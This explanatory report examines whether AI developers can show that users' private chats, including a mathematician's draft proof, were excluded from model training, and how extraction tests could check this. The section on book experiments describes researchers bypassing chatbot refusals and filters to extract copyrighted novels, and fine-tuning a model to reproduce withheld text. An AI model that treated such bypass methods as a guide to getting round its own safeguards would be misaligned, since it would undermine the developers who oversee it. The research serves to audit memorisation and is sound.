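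Rewriting is a bigger obstacle. A developer can have a model turn raw chats into clean questions and worked answers, and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was increasingly using AI models to clean, prepare and generate data. A rewritten proof can keep every step of the argument but none of the original sentences, and then a text search finds nothing. A Project Lily contractor's summary could have the same effect on a smaller scale. The developer could still trace each new example to its source if it recorded the number of the original chat, which takes little storage. The developers have not stated in their public notices whether they do this.

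Ratings often affect the final model indirectly. Developers use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts the answer that people would prefer and supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. The chats and ratings are then in the reward model's training files, but may not be in those of the model that the public uses. However, a score can carry very little information. It might teach a model to favour a certain style of argument, but it is hard to see how it could pass on a whole proof.

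Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on text that an older one generated, can pass on much more. If the older model learned Keller's method from her chat and used it in an answer, the new model could learn the method from that answer, even though its own files would contain only the older model's words. To rule out Keller's chat, the developer would have to search the files of every model that generated training data and every earlier checkpoint in the chain.

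Routine deletion can remove the original chat after a model has trained on it. Anthropic says that it will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but that the chat remains in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training. A user who deletes her chats after reading about a dispute destroys the best thing to compare with the training files, unless she exported them first. Uploaded documents can disappear sooner. In OpenAI's Enterprise workspaces, some temporary files can expire after 48 hours.

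### What de-identification removes

Developers also deliberately make training data harder to trace to a person, to protect privacy. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company removes the link between a chat and the user's ID, such as an email address, before it uses the chat, and filters or obscures sensitive data. The Canadian regulators report that OpenAI used another company's tool to filter data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since built its own tool, Privacy Filter, which looks for names, addresses, account numbers, private dates and other personal data, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

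Suppose Keller's chat begins, "Maria Keller, 12 May. The bound follows if we weight each point by its distance from the wall." A perfect filter would produce something like "[name], [date]. The bound follows if we weight each point by its distance from the wall." It would keep the whole idea but remove the only words that would let anyone credit her.

Masking names may not hide the author. The National Law Review points out that a sentence with no obvious identifier can reveal who a person is when read with the surrounding text. If only a handful of people work on a problem, a specialist can probably guess who wrote an anonymous draft about it.

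The Canadian regulators assessed OpenAI's filtering as a privacy measure. They accepted, partly because of the filter, that the benefits of training on chats were proportionate to the remaining risk. Three of the four offices nevertheless held that OpenAI should have obtained express consent. Privacy law protects information about people, so the regulators did not have to decide whether a filtered chat might still contain somebody's unpublished theorem.

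A developer that removes the link between chats and accounts may be unable to answer its own user. Anthropic tells people who make privacy requests that it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits what it can find for them. That statement is mainly about data from the web, but the same problem arises with a chat that no longer has an account attached. According to the Canadian regulators, OpenAI shows people personal information from its training data only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to them. Otherwise it tells them only whether their name appears. If the filter had removed Keller's name from her chat, a search for it would find nothing there, even if the files contained her whole proof.

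This may be why OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge had helped its models. A company that had cut these links might have to say the same to almost any customer whose chats were eligible for training, so OpenAI's admission is only weak evidence that it used the pair's drafts.

A developer could replace each account number with a code and keep the list matching codes to accounts in a separate, restricted system. It could then look up a user's chats on request. The list is a privacy risk, because anyone who stole it or obtained it through a court could link the chats to their users again, and a company that has promised to de-link chats has a fair reason to destroy it. A text search needs only the training files and the words the user supplies, so a developer that has destroyed the list but kept the files can still tell Keller whether her wording is in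 them, though not whether a rewritten version is.

### Records in other hands

Other people's records can establish that a developer received a draft and when, but they can rarely show that the developer trained on it. Keller can get some of the evidence herself. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, people on its personal plans can export their data, although the Canadian regulators found that the exported files were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. Dated screenshots of her settings, including the one for Codex environments, would help too. Coding agents that run on a user's own computer often leave session logs there that record the files they opened and the commands they ran.

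Those logs could show whether a draft was eligible for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that training data excludes raw content Claude fetches from connected services such as Google Drive, but includes anything copied directly into the conversation. If Keller used Claude, a log of how her draft reached it would show which rule applied.

If her employer manages her account, she may need its help retrieving her data. Users of OpenAI's Business and Enterprise workspaces cannot export their own data and must ask the workspace owner. Administrators can retrieve saved files through OpenAI's Compliance API, a programming interface for reviewing a workspace's data, but only while the files are active. An employer may not want to get involved in a dispute with a company whose software it depends on.

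Labelling contractors may hold task records and copies of prompts under confidentiality agreements. A contractor could confirm that a passage had come up for review but probably could not identify the author. OpenAI also stores content on outside providers' systems. A cloud host's billing and activity records might show when a large group of machines was running, which could support or contradict the developer's stated date for a training run. The host would not normally know what data the machines were reading. Wu notes that the remote tool servers a user connects to a model have their own retention policies, so a company she has forgotten about may still have a copy of the draft.

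### What developers publish

In December 2025 researchers from Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall reflects a harder test, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to meet, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which gives the average as 41. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those the researchers approached agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

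Stanford CRFM gave IBM a transparency score of 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. It found that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers, which may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 and o4-mini models, gives it one of the 20 points for data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI got no points for disclosing which of its products supplied training data, how much data it used or whether any outside party could inspect it. It also got none for telling users that it trains on their data, which seems harsh, since its help pages do tell them.

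None of the 20 indicators measures whether a company can find one person's text in its training data. IBM could score 95 and still be unable to answer Keller, and OpenAI's low score does not mean its internal records are poor.

Since that edition of the index, outsiders have supplied some of the most specific information about how OpenAI handles chats. Cox relied on leaks, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners published findings in May 2026 after a formal investigation. Even the regulators relied particularly on written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers and interviews with its employees.

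## Exclusion claims and the dates they rest on

Few users who suspect a developer of training on their private material ever see its records. They usually get an exclusion claim, the developer's statement that it did not use certain material to train a certain model. Most such claims amount to "no data from user U after date D trained model M", and a developer can mean several things by almost every part of that sentence.

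### What the sentence has to cover

Model M usually comes out of many training runs. Besides its own pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they include the runs behind any checkpoint it started from, any reward model that scored its answers and any older model that wrote some of its training text. The claim is true only if it is true of all of them:

for every training run behind M, the run's data contains nothing from U dated after D

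A developer can show in two ways that a given run excluded user U's data from after date D. If the run's data cutoff falls on or before D, the run used nobody's later data, and the developer doesn't need to look at U's account. If the cutoff falls after D, the developer has to show that it kept U's later data out, which required knowing which data was U's, applying the right setting on each day and running a filter that worked.

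Suppose a developer collected its last pretraining data on 31 March, its last fine-tuning chats on 15 June and its last reward-model ratings on 30 July, and used customers' reactions for reinforcement learning until the release in September. If D is 1 July, the dates alone show that the material was not in the pretraining or fine-tuning data. Whether it was kept out of the reward model and reinforcement learning data depends on the filter. A developer that mentioned only the March date would leave out the runs most likely to have used a customer's recent work.

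"Data from U" also includes more than the messages U typed. When Maria Keller, the invented mathematician with the draft proof, asks a chatbot to repair a step, the repaired step is in the model's reply, not in her prompt. She may also upload files, rate an answer or let a coding agent read a folder, and her co-author may paste the same draft into his own account. A contractor's summary of her chat, or a version cleaned up by another model, no longer has her name on it. A developer could train on all of these and still truthfully say that it never trained on Keller's prompts.

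The date can be just as ambiguous. Because OpenAI can train on any conversation that a user rates, a thumbs up from Keller in August could let it use a chat from May. Whether a claim about data "after 1 July" covers that chat depends on whether the developer dates the chat by when the messages were sent, when Keller rated it or when the developer's software copied it.

Even the word "trained" needs a definition. Willison (2026) describes his ongoing frustration at not knowing what AI companies mean by using his data "to improve model performance". The obvious meaning is that they copy chats into a training set, but a developer could also use chats to choose between two checkpoints, or to find subjects its model handles badly and then buy new exercises on them. In that last case, the developer doesn't train on customers' words, but their questions still affect what the model learns.

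### OpenAI's two-month statement

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out help from Buckmaster and Alpöge's de-identified data. On the evening of 9 September, Smithsonian Magazine reports, the company told the *New York Times* that it could say "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training". OpenAI gave Australia's ABC the same wording, which theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, posted on 11 September. The poster found the two months "very specific" and asked about all the earlier work.

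Two months back from 9 September is 9 July, so the period includes the breakthrough of 15 August, the computer-checked proof of 22 August and the drafts that followed. The most serious suspicion was that the model learned the pair's proof of blowup for the Euler equations from Buckmaster's prompts. If the statement is true, that did not happen. The phrase "in any way" also rules out influence through an employee reading the prompts or an agent looking them up.

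It covers a much narrower period. The project was nearly a year old, so most of it came before 9 July. Buckmaster calls progress in those months slow, but the pair were improving earlier results. Before August they had obtained a blowup with a smooth force for a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through a material such as sand. He gives no exact date for that result. If they had it, or were drafting towards it, before 9 July, the idea of using a smooth force was already in Codex before the two months began. The smooth force was the similarity that alarmed him when he heard about OpenAI's proof.

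The statement also covers only one person, one product and one kind of text. Buckmaster had asked about "our sessions in Codex", meaning his and Alpöge's, and the company answered about his prompts. A spokesperson may well have used "prompts" loosely to mean whole sessions, including Codex's replies. Loose wording less easily explains the missing co-author and the two-month limit.

It is also unclear what "the system" covers. OpenAI used Codex and GPT-6 Astra, as well as the new internal model, to produce and check the proof. The company's promise about training data extends to Astra and whichever model was running in Codex only if "the system" includes them.

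The new model's starting date is weaker evidence than it seems. Its training began on 28 August, only four days before the launch of the agents, which is very little time to build such a model from scratch. The run probably started from weights OpenAI already had, though the company has not said so. If it did, the data cutoffs of the earlier runs matter more than the new run's starting date. Those cutoffs might also explain the company's confidence. If OpenAI last collected user data for all these runs in June, it could rule out July and August by date alone, without opening anyone's account. It could not rule out the earlier months of the project that way.

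A single cutoff at the start of the new run could not be enough either. Training continued during the search, so the claim has to hold for the version that found the proof on 5 September.

OpenAI has not publicly explained how its two statements fit together, and nobody outside the company can tell which of several explanations is right. The statements may cover different periods, since the first had no time limit. They may cover different people and products, because the first referred to the pair's usage of OpenAI's products in general. For example, Alpöge's account might have allowed training when Buckmaster's did not. They may also refer to different models, in which case the pair's data could have helped some of "our models" but not the one that solved the problem.

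The company may also have learned more overnight. "Cannot rule out" described what it knew on Tuesday, and by Wednesday evening someone could have checked the account's settings or the dates of the training data. If Buckmaster had switched training off in early July, for example, that check would have led to a promise covering only the last two months. There is no public evidence that he switched it off.

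As an invented example of how much the second statement should reduce suspicion, suppose a neutral observer thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI trained on any of Buckmaster's Codex sessions. This is made up of a 6% chance that it used only sessions from before 9 July and a 4% chance that it used later ones. If the observer fully believes the statement, the 4% is ruled out, and the chance that OpenAI trained on any of the sessions falls to 6 out of 96, or a little over 6%. The statement rules out the cases in which the model could have copied the finished proof, but most of the original suspicion remains.

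OpenAI says it also offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used, and later the proof. The prompts could show whether somebody had given the pair's ideas to the agents, but not what the model had learned before anyone prompted it.

### Opting out from a date

Many exclusion claims depend on the user's settings. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, so personal users usually have to opt out to keep their work out of training. The table gives the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in the second half of 2026.

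| Service | Training by default? | How to change it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or file a request in the privacy portal | Conversations the user rates; sessions in Daybreak, a programme for security work |
| Codex on a personal account | Yes, for tasks | The same setting covers tasks; a separate one, "Include environments", covers extra context from the coding environment | Conversations the user rates |
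| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, and the API | No | The organisation can opt in | Feedback that users choose to share |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Only if the user allows it | Change the model improvement setting, or use an incognito chat | Conversations flagged for safety review; conversations the user rates |

The exceptions differ in scope. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train the models its safeguards team uses to detect misuse, a narrower purpose than training Claude itself. OpenAI also cites misuse as the reason for its Daybreak exception, but says it may use those sessions to improve its models even when the user has turned training off. A security researcher who pastes in an unpublished software flaw would need to know whether she was in a Daybreak session.

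An opt-out generally applies only to later conversations. OpenAI promises that once a user opts out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". The promise does not cover older conversations, a gap Thom complained about. If a mathematician opts out in June and in July continues a conversation she began in March, OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether her July messages count as a new conversation.

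Keller's invented history below shows how quickly eligible copies accumulate. She uses OpenAI's products and believes she opted out on 1 May.

| Date (2026) | What happens | Could OpenAI train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Keller pastes a draft into a personal ChatGPT account | Yes, by default |
| 1 May | She turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | New conversations no, the February one still yes |
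| 20 May | She pastes a corrected draft into a new chat and gives one reply a thumbs up | Yes, the whole conversation |
| 10 June | She runs Codex on a folder of drafts with "Include environments" on | Extra context from the folder, yes |
| 1 August | She moves to a workspace her university manages | No, by default |
| 12 August | Her co-author pastes the finished proof into his own personal account | Yes, by default |

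OpenAI could fully honour her opt-out and still train on the finished proof. If it responded to her complaint by checking the main setting on her personal account, it would see that she had opted out on 1 May and might tell her, in good faith, that it could not have trained on her later work.

Changes like her move in August are common. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced free workspaces for 100,000 researchers, beginning with 10,000 that summer. OpenAI does not train on data from these workspaces by default. Each researcher can invite up to four collaborators, but only from the same institution. A co-author at another institution, like Keller's, would need a different account, and its settings might differ.

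The owner of an organisation's API account can choose to share evaluation and fine-tuning data with OpenAI, for all projects or only some, and can reverse the decision at any time. A programmer at the organisation may never hear about it. The exclusion that applied to her code on a given day depends on what the owner had chosen by then, so "we don't train on business data by default" is not enough to show that her code was excluded.

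This is one reason Buckmaster's type of account matters, although, as Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* points out, it is unclear which he had. If both men had worked only in business accounts with sharing off, OpenAI could have cited its own policy to rule out training on their sessions. Its admission on 8 September weakly suggests that at least one of the accounts was eligible for training, but it could equally mean that nobody had yet checked.

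The terms also change. In March 2026 OpenAI listed ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of the personal services whose content it might train on. By June the examples were ChatGPT and Codex. Both lists began with "such as", so Codex may have fallen under the same rule all along. But a project that lasted nearly a year ran under more than one version of the page, so a careful claim would apply the terms in force on the day of each session.

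### Users' reports of settings switching back on

A user's memory of the training setting may not match the developer's log. In the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, people on the discussion site Hacker News complained that ChatGPT's training setting had turned itself back on. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collected the complaints. One user reported switching it off the week before and finding it on again that morning, and another reported finding it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, notably in the European Union, said their settings had stayed off for months or years.

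These are users' reports, and nobody has published a test that confirms them. People whose setting stayed off have little reason to post, so the thread is not evidence of how common the problem is. Some of the users may have misremembered, or changed the setting on a different account. The AI Downside, a site devoted to criticism of AI products, found no evidence that OpenAI was turning the setting back on deliberately, and suggested that some app updates or a lapsed subscription might reset it. An OpenAI employee wrote in the thread that the company took great care over privacy, but did not explain the reports.

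OpenAI did answer a related complaint. Users can opt out either in the app or through the privacy portal, and the developer Edoardo Contente suggested that doing only one might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said the company respects either choice.

If some of the reports are right, a company acting honestly could still train on chats from a user who had opted out. Suppose Keller's setting switched back on during an update in June. OpenAI's records would show that her account allowed training, and its filter would correctly let her June chats through. The company could then say that it never trains on chats from users who have opted out, which would be true according to its own records. Finding out what happened would require a history of the setting, with the time of each change and whether a person or the software made it.

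### Why a knowledge cutoff is a weak alibi

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, a date after which a model is supposed to know little about the world. The cutoff is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a later private chat, mainly because the date usually applies to the web pages and other documents used in pretraining. Developers can add chats at later stages of training, which may run for months after the last web page was added. A model with a stated cutoff in June could therefore have been trained on Keller's proof even if she wrote it in August.

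Those later stages can add a customer's work to a model without adding much information about recent events. If we guess that each fine-tuning example in the Olmo 3 recipe held 1,000 tokens, the examples would total less than 0.04% as much text as the pretraining data. A developer could take all its fine-tuning chats from August, and the finished model might still be unable to answer questions about that month's elections.

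Researchers also distinguish the stated cutoff from the effective cutoff, which is the date up to which a model seems to know a particular source, such as Wikipedia. The two often differ. A web crawl made in June contains many pages last edited years earlier, and a developer that removes near-duplicates may keep an old copy of a page and discard the new one. The model's knowledge then appears to end earlier than its data does. It is therefore risky to infer from a model's lack of knowledge about the summer that its developer added no data from those months.

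Questions about current events are a poor test because major news appears in thousands of documents, unlike a private draft, which appears in one. A correct answer can also mislead, since a model that can look things up, as OpenAI's agents could, may answer a question about late August from a page it has just opened.

A dated checkpoint is much better evidence. If a developer finished a model on 1 July and hasn't changed its weights since, the weights cannot contain a proof that somebody wrote on 15 August, whatever the user's settings were. The developer needs to show that the file is the one it saved in July, which it could do with a cryptographic fingerprint published at the time, and that the model produced the disputed text without looking anything up. This defence can work for an old model that people are still using, but not for a model like OpenAI's, which was still in training when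 it solved the problem.

### From press line to outside examiner

An exclusion claim can be precisely worded and still be wrong, so its value also depends on who makes it and what they checked. The weakest kind is the press line, an unsigned statement that a spokesperson relays to a reporter. The spokesperson seldom has first-hand knowledge of the training data, and readers cannot tell whether anyone searched it. A false press line often goes undiscovered, and the company suffers only some embarrassment if it is exposed.

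A scoped statement is better because it gives critics more claims to test. OpenAI could replace its two-month line with something like: "We searched the data for every training run behind the model that found the proof, up to the version in use on 5 September 2026, including reward models and models that wrote training text. We found no prompts, replies, files or ratings from Buckmaster's or Alpöge's accounts, of any date, and no text rewritten from them." One leaked file could prove such a statement false. A company that couldn't sign all of it would have to remove some words, and outsiders could see from the omissions where the doubt was.

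An engineer who signs a declaration under penalty of perjury risks prosecution for a deliberate lie, and in a lawsuit the other side's lawyers may be able to question her about what she searched, when, and how she knows the files were complete. But her declaration can cover only what she knows. The person who built the fine-tuning set may know nothing about the reward model, so a claim about the whole model may need several declarations.

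The next step up is to query the manifests and the files themselves and publish the method with the result. To measure how often the search misses text that is in the data, the engineers should also search for passages they know are there, preferably ones that the privacy filter has altered. Suppose they start from a 10% chance that the company trained on Keller's draft, as before, and the search finds no match. That chance falls to about 0.2% if the search misses 1 in 50 of the known passages, but only to about 4% if it misses 20 in 50. Readers couldn't tell these cases apart from an announcement that the company had searched and found nothing.

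None of these helps much if only the developer sees the evidence. *De La Torre v. LinkedIn*, the January 2025 suit over private messages, ended quickly because the plaintiff's lawyers were able to see it. Alessandro De La Torre had complained that LinkedIn quietly introduced a data-sharing setting in August 2024 and rewrote its privacy policy the next month to allow AI training. LinkedIn had also told users that opting out would not affect training already done, another example of the forward-only rule.

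LinkedIn's position was easier to prove than OpenAI's would be, because LinkedIn was excluding a whole category of data for every user. If a company's training software never connects to the database of private messages, an engineer can show that from the list of sources the software reads, without searching for anyone's words or relying on a filter. OpenAI trains on Codex sessions from personal accounts, so it would have to show that particular sessions stayed out. However, LinkedIn's other users have to trust De La Torre's lawyers on this.

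An outside examiner could search a developer's training runs on everybody's behalf. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how four organisations that study and test AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are working inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols provide for a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to resolve disputes. The same arrangement could work for questions about training data, as long as the examiner, not the company, decided which runs to search.

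Buckmaster or Thom could give the examiner a few distinctive passages under seal. The examiner would run the search on OpenAI's machines, add some known passages as a control, and publish only the dates and runs covered and whether anything matched. OpenAI would not have to reveal its training recipe or anyone else's chats, and the mathematicians would not have to hand their unpublished work to the company a second time.

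## Evidence from what the model says

An outsider who cannot get the developer's files searched can still test the finished model by trying to make it reproduce the private text, a method researchers call extraction. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model, given the opening of a passage from its training data, would sometimes continue it word for word, and researchers have since done the same with whole novels. The method suits someone like Maria Keller, the invented mathematician, because she needs only her draft and access to the model. If the model reproduced a long passage of her unpublished draft, that would be better evidence than any company statement, but she would learn almost nothing if it didn't.

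### Measuring what comes back

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens of a text, prompts the model with the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Researchers therefore often calculate the probability of the right continuation:

probability of the continuation = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

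Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the correct first token, p₂ the probability that it gives to the correct second token after the first, and so on. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about once in 200 tries. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if the product is at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. By the paper's calculation, one version of Meta's Llama 1 would continue a passage from *The Great Gatsby* correctly about one time in three.

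Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can get these probabilities in a single run. A chatbot's customer usually sees only the text, and has to estimate them by repeating the prompt many times and counting the results.

A model has memorised a passage if its weights make that passage far more likely than comparable text it wasn't trained on. Verbatim memorisation is word for word, while near-verbatim memorisation allows small differences, such as a changed spelling or a dropped word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a program that finds runs of matching words, joins runs that are only a few words apart, and keeps passages with at least 100 matching words. A test on a private draft also needs to allow small differences, because the developer's privacy filter may have replaced names and dates before training.

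### What guessing would give

A match is evidence of training only if a model that never saw the text would be unlikely to produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When they tested the next ten tokens, the model got 7.5% of the training passages exactly right, but it also got about 1.8% of the later passages right. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be explained by guessing. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

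The same comparison exposes tests that give a positive result for any text. One procedure searches for an odd prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It can make Llama 2 produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and colleagues found that it also made the model produce a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. A claimant who keeps rewording a prompt until her text appears may unknowingly be doing something similar. Keller could guard against this by testing passages from the draft she pasted into ChatGPT alongside passages from a similar draft that has never left her computer, with the same number of attempts for each.

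### What the book experiments found

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and other developers trained on. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised very little of most of them, but the passages it could continue from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* covered about 96% of the text. Starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got it to write out almost the entire novel. The average extraction rate across Books3 was about 0.6%, which is a poor guide to any one book.

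The researchers ran the same test on books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. In one of these novels, the most likely continuation had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

Larger models generally memorised more, and longer prompts extracted more of what they had memorised. With Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, 50-token prompts extracted about 12.5% of the book from Llama 3.1 70B, and 800-token prompts extracted nearly 80%. Longer prompts extracted nothing from a novel that the model had not seen. Repetition in the training data also increases memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found a strong correlation between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of it models had memorised, presumably because people quote and copy popular books all over the web.

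Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because developers train them to refuse requests for copied text and add filters that block it. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation requests | Had to bypass safeguards? |
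|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Attempts on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, failed at the first step with every model. The judges in two US copyright cases decided in 2025 both noted that evidence like this was missing.

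### Text from users' conversations

The most important difference between a private draft and Harry Potter is that the draft may appear in the training data only once. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), experimenters trained a small model on planted conversations, repeating some of them 4 or 16 times, and found that most kinds of planted text leaked significantly only at 16 repetitions. According to *Position* (2026), a review of research on training, apparent cases of a model memorising something it saw once are often reconstructions of text that follows a template.

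Fine-tuning might seem riskier, since the datasets are smaller and developers often go through them several times. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned four models with three passes over 5,040 questions and answers in mathematics and coding, which stood in for user-contributed conversations. They then asked the models for questions on about 400 topics, averaging 100 attempts per topic. The models reproduced between 1.2% and 2.4% of the training questions nearly word for word, compared with 0.5% or less before fine-tuning. A malicious contributor can raise the rate by planting examples in the data.

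Keller would have one advantage over those researchers, who did not use the questions themselves as prompts, because she could prompt the model with the opening of her own text. In other ways her chances are worse, because a commercial developer's fine-tuning set may hold millions of examples. Furukawa and Oprea also found that fewer questions leaked when they trained the models to predict only the assistant's replies, which is a common way to fine-tune a chatbot. Keller's messages would then serve as context, but the model would not be trained to reproduce them.

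The content of her draft may also affect whether a model repeats it. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly memorised passages that overlapped heavily with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of passages from mathematical web pages, the median overlap was about 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for the rest. This makes original work harder to trace, because the more a draft differs from everything else in the data, the less likely a model is to repeat it.

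### What a long match is worth

If a model reproduced a long passage of Keller's draft, she would have the strongest evidence an outsider can get. Suppose a neutral observer initially sees a 10% chance that the developer trained on the draft. Suppose also that, under her test, a model trained on the draft would reproduce a long passage 2% of the time, and one not trained on it would do so once in 100,000 cases.

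| Result of the test (all figures invented) | Probability if used | Probability if not used | Chance of use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long match | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 99.6% |
| Long match, with other routes still open | 0.02 | 0.01 | 18% |
| No match | 0.98 | almost 1 | 9.8% |

A developer's lawyers would argue for the second row. A long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the text could have reached the model by another route.

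The draft may be public without Keller knowing, in a co-author's code repository or an old set of lecture notes. Searching for exact phrases isn't enough to rule this out. When Liu and colleagues searched two huge collections of web pages for passages that models had reproduced from books, about 90% of those longer than 150 words seemed to be absent. When they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% still seemed to be absent.

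The model may also have looked the text up, or the chatbot may have carried it over from one of Keller's earlier conversations through a memory feature. She should turn off web search and other tools, and run the test from an account that has never held the draft. Training should be off in that account, or the test itself could give the developer a new copy. The prompt also must not reveal the answer. Liu and colleagues prompted models with plot summaries, which often contained phrases from the book, so they did not count matching words that were already in the prompt.

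Unlike a novel, a draft from a private chat may include sentences the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot may produce them again simply because that is how it writes. Keller's best passages for the test are therefore ones she wrote herself, preferably with something arbitrary in them, such as an odd example or a mistake.

### Why silence proves little

Cooper and colleagues distinguish between text a model has memorised and text that someone could realistically extract. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reproduce only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable passages that still counted as memorised were so unlikely to be generated that, at a thousand attempts a second, extracting one could take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

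Chatbot training can keep a model from reproducing even text it has memorized well. When Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o plot summaries of passages from 81 books, it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. They then fine-tuned it on Haruki Murakami's novels to expand summaries into full text, and it reproduced long passages by unrelated authors. Reproduced passages of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The paper's headline figure, up to 85–90% of a book, is weaker evidence because it counts runs as short as five words, which a good model can sometimes predict without having memorized them. The long passages are very unlikely to have been produced that way, and fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost none of them.

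In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar with private details. They trained small models to link people's names with their email addresses, then trained them on other text until they recalled fewer of the links. A little fine-tuning on the models' own guesses raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses, but did not raise it in a matching model that had not. Email addresses often follow a pattern, and the effect weakened sharply with random pairings, so it may be much smaller for a page of mathematics.

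Filters can also hide a match. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been about to recite. GPT-4.1 refused to go beyond the first chapter of Harry Potter, and Ahmed and colleagues noticed that it might refuse a request and later fulfil an identical one. A single refusal therefore doesn't show whether the weights contain the text.

All this limits what a developer can claim from its own tests. If OpenAI announced that its model did not reproduce Thom's conversations when prompted, that would be slightly stronger evidence than Thom's own failure to get the model to reproduce them, because the company can remove the filters and read the model's probabilities directly. Statistical tests that use those probabilities can detect fainter traces than reproduced text. Still, the tests would probably miss a model that had trained on each conversation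 only once.

### Tracing ideas

Extraction looks for reproduced wording, but mathematicians mostly worry about their ideas. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene in which a tall, gaunt figure steps out of the trees to face a young knight, much as in the novel's prologue. The characters and events were recognisable, but the program found no matching passage. The model could have learned the plot from reviews, fan sites or summaries, so the resemblance does not show that it was trained on the novel.

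A proof is even easier to restate. A model could reword Keller's sentence, "The bound follows if we weight each point by its distance from the wall," as "Let w(x) denote the distance from x to the boundary, and estimate the weighted integral." The step is the same, but no long run of words matches. Someone who had never seen her draft might also find that step, since the problem limits which steps will work.

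Researchers can instead match texts by meaning, using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared text generated by OLMo 2 with the model's fine-tuning data this way. In one case the model had reproduced a maths question and its solution but changed the multiple-choice options. The embedding score was 0.99 out of 1, while comparing characters gave only 0.70, too low to count as memorised under a common rule. The researchers estimate that matching characters misses at least nine-tenths of the extractable data that matching by meaning can find.

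Barbero and colleagues could search OLMo 2's public training data for the source. Buckmaster and Thom have no such data to search, and two independent proofs of the same theorem might also score high for similarity. To use matching ideas as evidence, they would need to know how often a model that had never seen their work would produce the same ideas.

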